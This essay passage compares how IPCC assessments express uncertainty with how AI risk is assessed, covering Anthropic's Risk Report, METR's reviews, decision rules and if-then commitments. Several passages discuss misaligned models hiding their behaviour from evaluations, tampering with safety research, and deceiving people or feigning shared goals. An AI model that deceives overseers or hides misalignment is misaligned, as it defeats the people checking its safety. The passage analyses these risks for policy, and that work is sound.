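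A larger experiment in 2014 covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Some participants saw sentences with only the IPCC's words, and others also saw a numerical range next to each word. One sentence said that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. Most people took this to mean a probability of around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* puts the number of participants at 10,000 and reports that only 27% read the words as the IPCC intended. Adding the numbers raised this to 40%.

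Readers took every term to mean a probability closer to 50% than intended. This makes near-certain warming sound doubtful and unlikely disasters sound too likely. If people misread "very unlikely" by as much as they misread "very likely", they would take it to mean about 30%.

Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC pair probability words with numerical ranges and let authors narrow a range when the data allow. If "likely" meant 60 to 85% by default, for example, they could write "likely (65% to 75%)". Ho, Budescu and colleagues tested scales with ranges based on how people already use the words, and readers understood these better than the IPCC's (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*).

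Experts also mix up the two scales. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, by Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues, surveyed IPCC authors and found that they gave a likelihood term a wider probability range when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Widening a range is sensible when the evidence is weak, but if the writers of a finding have already widened it, a reader who widens it again counts the same uncertainty twice.

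A more basic problem for catastrophic risk is that the scale has no separate terms for probabilities well below 1%. A 1% chance of human extinction and a one-in-a-million chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", although avoiding the first would be worth 10,000 times as much as avoiding the second.

### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

The IPCC's reports have given these ranges for sea level rise by about 2100, from the lowest figure for any emissions scenario to the highest. The start and end dates differ slightly between reports.

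| Report | Projected rise |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 9 to 88 cm |
| 2007 | 18 to 59 cm |
| 2013 | 28 to 98 cm |
| 2021 | 28 to 101 cm |

The 2007 range for sea-level rise left out future rapid changes in ice flow. It assumed that the extra flow from Greenland and Antarctica would continue at the rate of 1993 to 2003. According to the report, the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the flow increased in line with warming. Larger values were possible, but scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper limit.

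The assessment therefore disclosed the gap, and better information about other causes of sea-level rise explained much of the narrowing since 2001. But someone who read the range without its note would have thought the worst case was 29 cm lower, when the range omitted the process most likely to cause the worst case.

The 2021 report handled the same problem better. Besides the range in the table, it warned with low confidence that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The warning drew partly on Jonathan Bamber's panel of ice experts. An engineer choosing a site for a nuclear power station needs the 2-metre figure even though the evidence for it is weak.

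### Do scientists understate the extremes?

*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse et al., 2013) argues that the sea-level range was part of a pattern of cautious projections. It attributes the pattern to scientists valuing restraint and scepticism, which makes them worry more about raising a false alarm than about missing a real danger. Part of its evidence is that the central projection in the IPCC's 2001 report had the sea rising by less than 2 mm a year at first, while satellites had measured about 3.3 mm.

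Writing by consensus can strengthen this tendency. Suppose that 17 of a chapter's 20 authors give rapid ice loss a 1% chance and the other three give it 30%. The average is about 5%, but most of the authors would vote for "exceptionally unlikely", which means a probability of 1% or less. To counter this, the guidance note warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and asks them to describe the tails.

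Scientists have also overestimated climate change and its effects. The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035, a claim the IPCC withdrew in 2010. Its first report, in 1990, predicted faster warming than occurred. But when Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 past projections of global temperature with observations, they found no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming. Ten of the projections were consistent with the observations. That number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for differences between the projected and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate.

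The argument that official assessments are too cautious looks weak for temperature, which researchers can model well. It looks stronger for ice sheets, where researchers had no accepted model of the process and left it out. AI catastrophe is more like the ice sheets because it also lacks an accepted model.

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers also study extreme outcomes too little. They cited a text analysis which found that IPCC reports mentioned warming of 3°C or more too rarely given its likelihood, and they called for a special report on catastrophic climate change. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers already gave too much attention to implausible emissions scenarios such as RCP8.5.

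Climate researchers can be right both that their field overuses extreme scenarios and that it neglects extreme consequences. They might publish hundreds of studies estimating how RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, would affect wheat yields without investigating whether crop failures, migration and war could together bring down a state.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI experts therefore face less political pressure to tone down a warning, though they may still be cautious by habit.

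The report has no scale like the IPCC's and mostly describes disagreement in words. On jobs, according to Computer Weekly, it says that some expect new work to offset the losses and others expect much lower employment and wages. The report also notes that experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, but it gives no probability of its own. It says forecasting is difficult because technical breakthroughs are unpredictable, economic conditions change and institutions respond in different ways.

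That is a defensible reason not to give a number, and the IPCC also withholds probabilities when it understands a process poorly. But "some experts" could mean a twentieth of them or half. A panel that doesn't want to endorse a probability can still report how widely experts' estimates differ, and it can use a confidence scale, which needs no probabilities. On such a scale, the forecast of much lower employment would have low agreement and limited evidence. The report's observation that junior jobs in writing and translation seem most at risk might warrant somewhat more confidence, because it relies on early data.

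### A low risk with weak evidence

AI companies now publish assessments of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Such harm covers much more than extinction, including actions that make a later disaster more likely, such as a model tampering with safety research. The report supports its rating with a series of verbal judgements. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally, and "somewhat likely" that people would prevent the catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists.

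Converting these terms into numbers shows how large a risk they could describe. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. "Somewhat likely" is not on the scale, but if it means a 60% chance that someone would stop the harm, the chance that such misalignment exists and nobody would stop the harm could be as high as 4%. That is before allowing for the chance that the model never attempts the harm or is too weak to succeed.

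Anthropic supports its judgement of "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with the evidence on climate sensitivity, combining them works only if their errors are independent, and a model that could hide its behaviour might invalidate several of them at once. Suppose the initial probability of severe misalignment is 20%, and each of the four findings is a third as likely with a misaligned model that cannot hide it as with an aligned model. Together, the findings lower the probability to 0.3%. If there is also a 20% chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to make all four uninformative, they lower it only to 5%. Much of the case therefore depends on Anthropic's separate argument that its models are unlikely to have such abilities.

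Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but removed nothing.

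A single scale cannot express this result. If the reviewers had said only "low", readers would have missed their doubts about the evidence. If they had said "medium" to reflect those doubts, they would have misstated their best guess. In the IPCC's form, the finding might read:

> It is very unlikely that Anthropic's models of July 2026 would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (low confidence; limited evidence, medium agreement).

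Reading "low" as "very unlikely" is a guess, and the 10% upper limit of "very unlikely" may be much higher than the reviewers had in mind. The level of agreement is based on only two organisations, one of which built the models. The IPCC's guidance is to report low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, which would include this one, and to explain them carefully.

Splitting the finding in two would be more useful. Assessors might have medium confidence that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, but only low confidence that they were free of severe misalignment. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and its chance of being severely misaligned could be anywhere from 5 to 50%. The combined risk is then between 0.1 and 1%. If a later model has an 80% chance of being capable enough and the range for misalignment is unchanged, the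 combined risk is between 4 and 40%. The same uncertainty about alignment therefore matters much more for the later model.

A rating can also stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for risks from automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. On the IPCC's scales, the likelihood would stay the same and the confidence would fall. Over the same period, the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", although Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low". A reader who saw only the ratings would think that the risk from misalignment had grown and would miss the drop in confidence about automated research.

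The IPCC's confidence scale covers all the available evidence, so a reviewer of a company's risk assessment also has to say whether the company's own document supports its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

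METR assessed automated research again in November, with far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

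Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. Climate scientists can check the IPCC's confidence ratings against the underlying studies, but readers of METR's ratings have to trust METR about whatever Anthropic removed.

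## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

A government may have only weak evidence that a risk is low and still have to decide whether a company may release its next model. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Decision theorists have since proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty. People who agree on all the facts can arrive at opposite policies if they use different rules.

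### Four rules and one table

Suppose a government can let companies deploy advanced AI quickly, let them deploy it slowly with safeguards, or forbid it. The payoffs below are invented. Zero stands for a world without advanced AI, and −1,000 for a catastrophe.

| | AI is safe anyway | AI is dangerous, but safeguards work | AI is dangerous, and safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy quickly | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
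| Deploy slowly with safeguards | 70 | 60 | −50 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, slow deployment gives people time to notice the failure and shut the systems down after a damaging crisis. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of policy *a* in state *s*.

Expected utility uses one best-guess probability *p*(*s*) for each state and picks the policy with the highest average payoff:

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

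If the two dangerous states have a 1% chance each, quick deployment averages 78 and slow deployment 68.7, so the rule picks quick deployment. If they have a 5% chance each, the averages are −10 and 63.5, and the rule picks slow deployment. The choice changes when the total chance of danger passes about 2.9%. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of an AI catastrophe was 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, so the rule would pick quick deployment with the superforecasters' figure and slow deployment with the experts'.

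Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s)$$

The worst cases are −1,000, −50 and 0, so maximin rules out deployment. It would still rule it out if slow deployment gained a million in the first two columns and lost only 1 in the third.

Minimax regret looks at how far each policy falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

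$$\min_a \max_s \left[\max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s)\right]$$

| Regret | Safe anyway | Safeguards work | Safeguards fail | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy quickly | 0 | 1,060 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Deploy slowly with safeguards | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Do not deploy | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

Under this rule, the government would choose slow deployment, because lost benefits count as a kind of harm. The rule's weakness is that the choice can depend on options nobody would choose. If the loss from the crisis in the last column were 80 instead of 50, the government would still choose slow deployment, but removing quick deployment from the options would change the choice to no deployment.

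The fourth rule is a compromise between having one probability and having none. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because anyone who thought red unlikely there should be glad to bet on black. Economists call the preference ambiguity aversion. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned it into a rule in 1989. The chooser keeps a set *P* of probabilities they consider reasonable, finds each policy's lowest average payoff over the set, and picks the policy for which that figure is highest:

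$$\max_a \min_{p \in P} \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

If the total chance of danger could be anywhere from 1 to 20%, split evenly between the two dangerous states, the lowest averages are −120 for quick deployment, 57 for slow deployment and 0 for none. The rule therefore picks slow deployment. If the set of probabilities also included a 60% chance that safeguards fail, the lowest average for slow deployment would drop to −2 and the rule would pick no deployment, so the result depends heavily on who draws up the set. The rule is equivalent to expected utility when the set contains a single probability, and to maximin when it contains every possible probability.

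### A disaster that AI could have prevented

So far, we have assumed in the table that a world without AI is safe. We now add a fourth state, in which there is a pandemic or other disaster that only advanced AI could prevent. Quick deployment prevents it and is worth 100, while no deployment is worth −1,000. Slow deployment is worth 60 if it arrives in time and −1,000 if it arrives too late. To calculate expected utility, we give this state a 0.1% chance, taken from the first column. Its chance ranges from 0 to 1% in the set of probabilities.

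| Rule | Original table | Slow deployment arrives in time | Slow deployment arrives too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, 2% danger | Quick | Quick | Quick |
| Expected utility, 10% danger | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Maximin | None | Slow | Three-way tie |
| Minimax regret | Slow | Slow | Quick |
| Set of probabilities, 1 to 20% danger | Slow | Slow | Slow |

Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses probabilities, so the disaster would change their recommendations in the same way even if its chance were one in a trillion. In the last column, minimax regret favors quick deployment only because its largest regret is 1,060, compared with 1,100 for the other policies. Someone who used expected utility and put the danger from AI at 10% would switch to quick deployment only if they thought the chance of a preventable disaster during the delay was at least about 7%.

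All four rules also require a list of the columns, which Carpenter and colleagues doubt anyone can produce for AI. A broad column such as "safeguards fail" partly avoids the problem, but the analyst still has to guess how bad the failure would be.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts from a proposed plan. Analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions. They use statistical software to find the few assumptions shared by the runs in which the plan misses its goals, then revise the plan and repeat the search. People who disagree about probabilities can all take part, because nobody has to say how likely a future is until the end. At that point, they only have to judge whether the conditions that make the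 plan fail are likely enough to worry about.

Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes applied an early version of this approach to climate policy in 1996. They compared doing little, stabilising emissions, and an adaptive policy that changed in response to new observations. Each of the two fixed policies did well where its assumptions held but could fail badly elsewhere. The adaptive policy avoided the large errors, which is unsurprising because it alone could be adjusted as evidence came in.

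In 2010, Lempert and David Groves studied a case closer to a real decision, the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan became very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Letting the agency adapt its plan over time removed nearly three quarters of the high-cost outcomes. Also starting some recycling and groundwater storage earlier raised that to more than 80%.

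People using the method still have to define failure, set the range for each assumption and decide how much to pay to avoid the remaining failures. A plan that fails in 5% of the runs does not have a 5% chance of failing, just as a count of climate scenarios is not a probability. The search can vary only what is in the model, and nobody has a tested model for AI like the water agency's model of its reservoirs and pipes. But analysts could still use the method on narrower questions, such as when a rule requiring safety tests would fail. Predictably, it would fail if the tests took longer than the time between model releases.

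### What difference the rules made to climate policy

Economists have run several of these rules through integrated assessment models. *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty* (Römer, Huang and Römer, 2025), a working draft, studies a planner who does not know which of 31 climate models is right. When the planner relied on one model at a time, the dates for eliminating emissions ranged from 2050 to 2120. A planner who gave every model the same probability and maximised expected utility would eliminate emissions from 2075, although only 30% of the models led to that policy when used alone. The hottest models have more influence because they predict the greatest losses.

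Römer and colleagues then made the planner averse to ambiguity. If *π*\*(*θ*) is the planner's initial probability for model *θ*, and *V*(*θ*) is welfare under a policy if that model is right, the planner judges the policy with probabilities proportional to

$$\pi^*(\theta)\, e^{-V(\theta)/\kappa}$$

The rule gives extra weight to models in which the policy turns out badly. It approaches expected utility as *κ* grows and maximin as *κ* approaches zero. In the invented AI table, a planner with a best guess of 2% danger and a *κ* of 500 would judge quick deployment as if the danger were about 16%, and would prefer slow deployment.

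The strongest aversion that Römer and colleagues tried moved the end of emissions from 2075 to 2060. The effect was smaller when they gave more weight to models that had reproduced past temperatures well, since this reduced the influence of the hottest models. Fifteen years is a modest change for such a cautious planner. Part of the reason must be that the planner can respond only to the scenarios in the analysis. The worst of these combined the hottest of 31 models with a damage function that rises with the square of temperature. Adding Weitzman's steeper damage curve would probably produce a larger effect.

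David Anthoff and Richard Tol applied minimax regret to the carbon tax in 2014 and found that it made little difference. Maximising expected welfare gave a tax of $120 per tonne of carbon. They approximated minimax regret by using high percentiles of regret instead of the maximum, and got $100 to $170. A rule that considered only welfare in the worst outcomes gave taxes from $20 to $330, depending on how many outcomes counted as the worst. A carbon tax can be set at any level, so a cautious planner can raise it. With AI, the choice may be between a few very different policies, and a small change in the rule can then lead it to select a very different one.

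Weitzman's insurance argument is a form of expected utility reasoning, because it weights each model by a probability. Unlike maximin, it does not require anyone to act as if the worst will happen. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of 12°C of warming, people should give up at most 5% of consumption under the DICE damage function and 53% under Weitzman's. Someone who considers the two functions equally likely to be right should be willing to give up 37%, well above the midpoint of 29%. Someone who gives Weitzman's function only a 10% chance of being right should still be willing to give up 14%.

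### Waiting to learn

A government might also wait to decide until it knows more. In the original table, with a 5% chance of each dangerous state, slow deployment averages 63.5. If the government could find out the true state first, it would deploy quickly when AI was safe, slowly when safeguards worked, and not at all otherwise, for an average of 93. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it reveals the true state and reduces the benefits by less than about 32%.

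Quick deployment gives up this chance, because nobody can undo a catastrophe. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that an irreversible step should have to meet a higher standard than a reversible one, even for people who are not averse to risk. This is hard to apply to climate because both choices are partly irreversible. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, and money spent on a wind farm can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, warns that waiting may make no sense if the climate changes permanently in the meantime. He also cites Charles Kolstad's suggestion that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more room to adjust.

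Tipping points strengthen the case for early action. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a study in which five interacting tipping points raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. In a model with a single tipping point, the cost falls sharply once the tipping has happened, because the carbon price is treated as a payment for keeping open the option of avoiding it. If crossing one threshold makes crossing others more likely, the price can rise instead.

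With AI, the balance depends on whether safety researchers learn to control systems before developers build them. Suppose the research takes two years for systems of a certain ability and building them takes four, so no pause is needed. If development becomes four times as fast, the systems arrive after one year, and developers would have to pause for another year to have the safeguards ready. If AI also makes safety research four times as fast, the research takes six months and developers don't have to pause.

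Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks safety work is falling behind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he calls for slower improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so it is not a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposals for legislation include a speed limit on AI improving itself. But Amodei opposes stopping altogether, because he thinks it is infeasible, would forgo great benefits, and would risk letting authoritarian states build AI first.

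Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. The two disagree mainly about how long the research will take. If it needs ten years and the systems are one year away, slowing down by a year or two would help little. A pause is also harder to reverse than it looks, because a country that loses its lead may not regain it.

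### Sunstein's case for precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2023). He builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense under three conditions: nobody can give reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above what the safest option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for climate change and genetically modified crops, and added that the threat must be realistic. Without that requirement, anyone could reverse a decision by thinking up a new disaster. However, deciding which threats are realistic is already a rough judgement of probability.

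Some economists deny that Knight's kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that the dogs still face real uncertainty. He asks what basis anyone could have for putting the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

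This is a persuasive argument against precise probabilities, but Sunstein also accepts that regulators can usually narrow the range, perhaps to between 1% and 5%. If they can, maximin ignores that information, while the rule for sets of probabilities would use it.

The strongest objection to maximin is that avoiding the worst case can mean giving up too much. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many hazards whose probabilities it doesn't know, and that could ruin itself by removing the worst case for even one of them. He also imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A society following maximin would ban it. He therefore proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it.

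His questions give a clear answer for part of the invented table. Choosing slow over quick deployment gives up 30 if AI is safe and avoids a loss of 1,000 if it is not. Choosing no deployment over slow deployment gives up 60 or 70 to avoid a loss of 50. The argument therefore supports safeguards much more strongly than a ban. If AI could also extend people's lives, as in some of Jones's models, a ban would give up even more. But if the safeguards could fail so badly that slow deployment also ended in catastrophe, the case for a ban would be much stronger.

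Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when people face a possible catastrophe of unknown probability and can't safely wait to learn more. If they take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That remark is hard to reconcile with his example of a society that ruins itself through precaution. He also admits that two standard cases for maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

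Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, describes AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, but the 2023 survey of AI researchers supports that figure for only one version of its question. Tokson sensibly concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it impedes probably outweigh the harms, but maximin does not include that comparison.

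Others would rather let society learn from experience. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while people learn. She prefers rules for particular uses of AI. This approach works well for a biased hiring tool or a faulty chatbot, where victims can be compensated and the tool corrected, but not for a harm that leaves nobody to learn from it.

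### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should instead prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting, and more technical expertise in government. They call the general aim resilience, which is society's ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning.

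They don't think ordinary compromise will work, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products exposed to the same flaw. Releasing models openly would spread power and let more people build defences, but it might make a superintelligence impossible to control.

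Their principle settles the easy cases. They recommend that governments cautiously promote open releases and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than expected. This recommendation depends on an estimate of the risk, even if they never state it as a number. It also fits poorly with their readiness to change course, because nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Delaying the release of the most capable models would be easier to reverse.

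In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. An incident reporting system would probably pass both tests. But if the risk is high, a government that adopted only policies that pass both tests might do far too little. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that the omitted restrictions could fail or backfire because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, though this is itself a forecast.

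### Commitments triggered by measurements

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if it does. Under an if-then commitment, developers must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and must delay the model if necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

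In his main example, the trigger is an AI model that could advise someone on building a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education but no special expertise, and might have $50,000 and six months. If the model would give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%, the developer may release it only in a form that even a determined person could not get such advice from. The developer must also store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A sceptic who thinks such a model is decades away can accept this policy, because until then it requires little more than running the tests.

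The approach needs tests that show when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023 and applied its stricter safeguards to some models in May 2025. When it announced a new version, Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

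Karnofsky proposes a buffer to allow for imperfect tests, so that safeguards take effect before a model reaches the dangerous level. Faster development requires a larger buffer. If testing and safeguards take a year and a capability doubles every four months, the trigger has to be at 1/8 of the dangerous level, or at 1/64 if the capability doubles every two months. A trigger as low as 1/64 would catch many harmless models, which would make the commitment much less appealing to the sceptics.

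Competition is the other weakness. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold back companies in a race, and suggested an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals were about to overtake it. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that a company acting alone may be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciates the honesty but thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments.

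The commitments did have some effect. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A legal duty to publish a framework is weaker than a duty to stop, but it also applies to competitors.

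The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what triggers for a pause people would have written in 2020. One plausible trigger would have been an AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals. The post argues that models have now done this, or nearly so, and that companies should therefore pause. Committing in advance is meant to stop developers from reopening the question once a model reaches a trigger. Someone could still object that a trigger written in 2020 would have been a crude guess, and that a model which deceives researchers in a test may be too weak to do much harm, but developers could say the same about any trigger.
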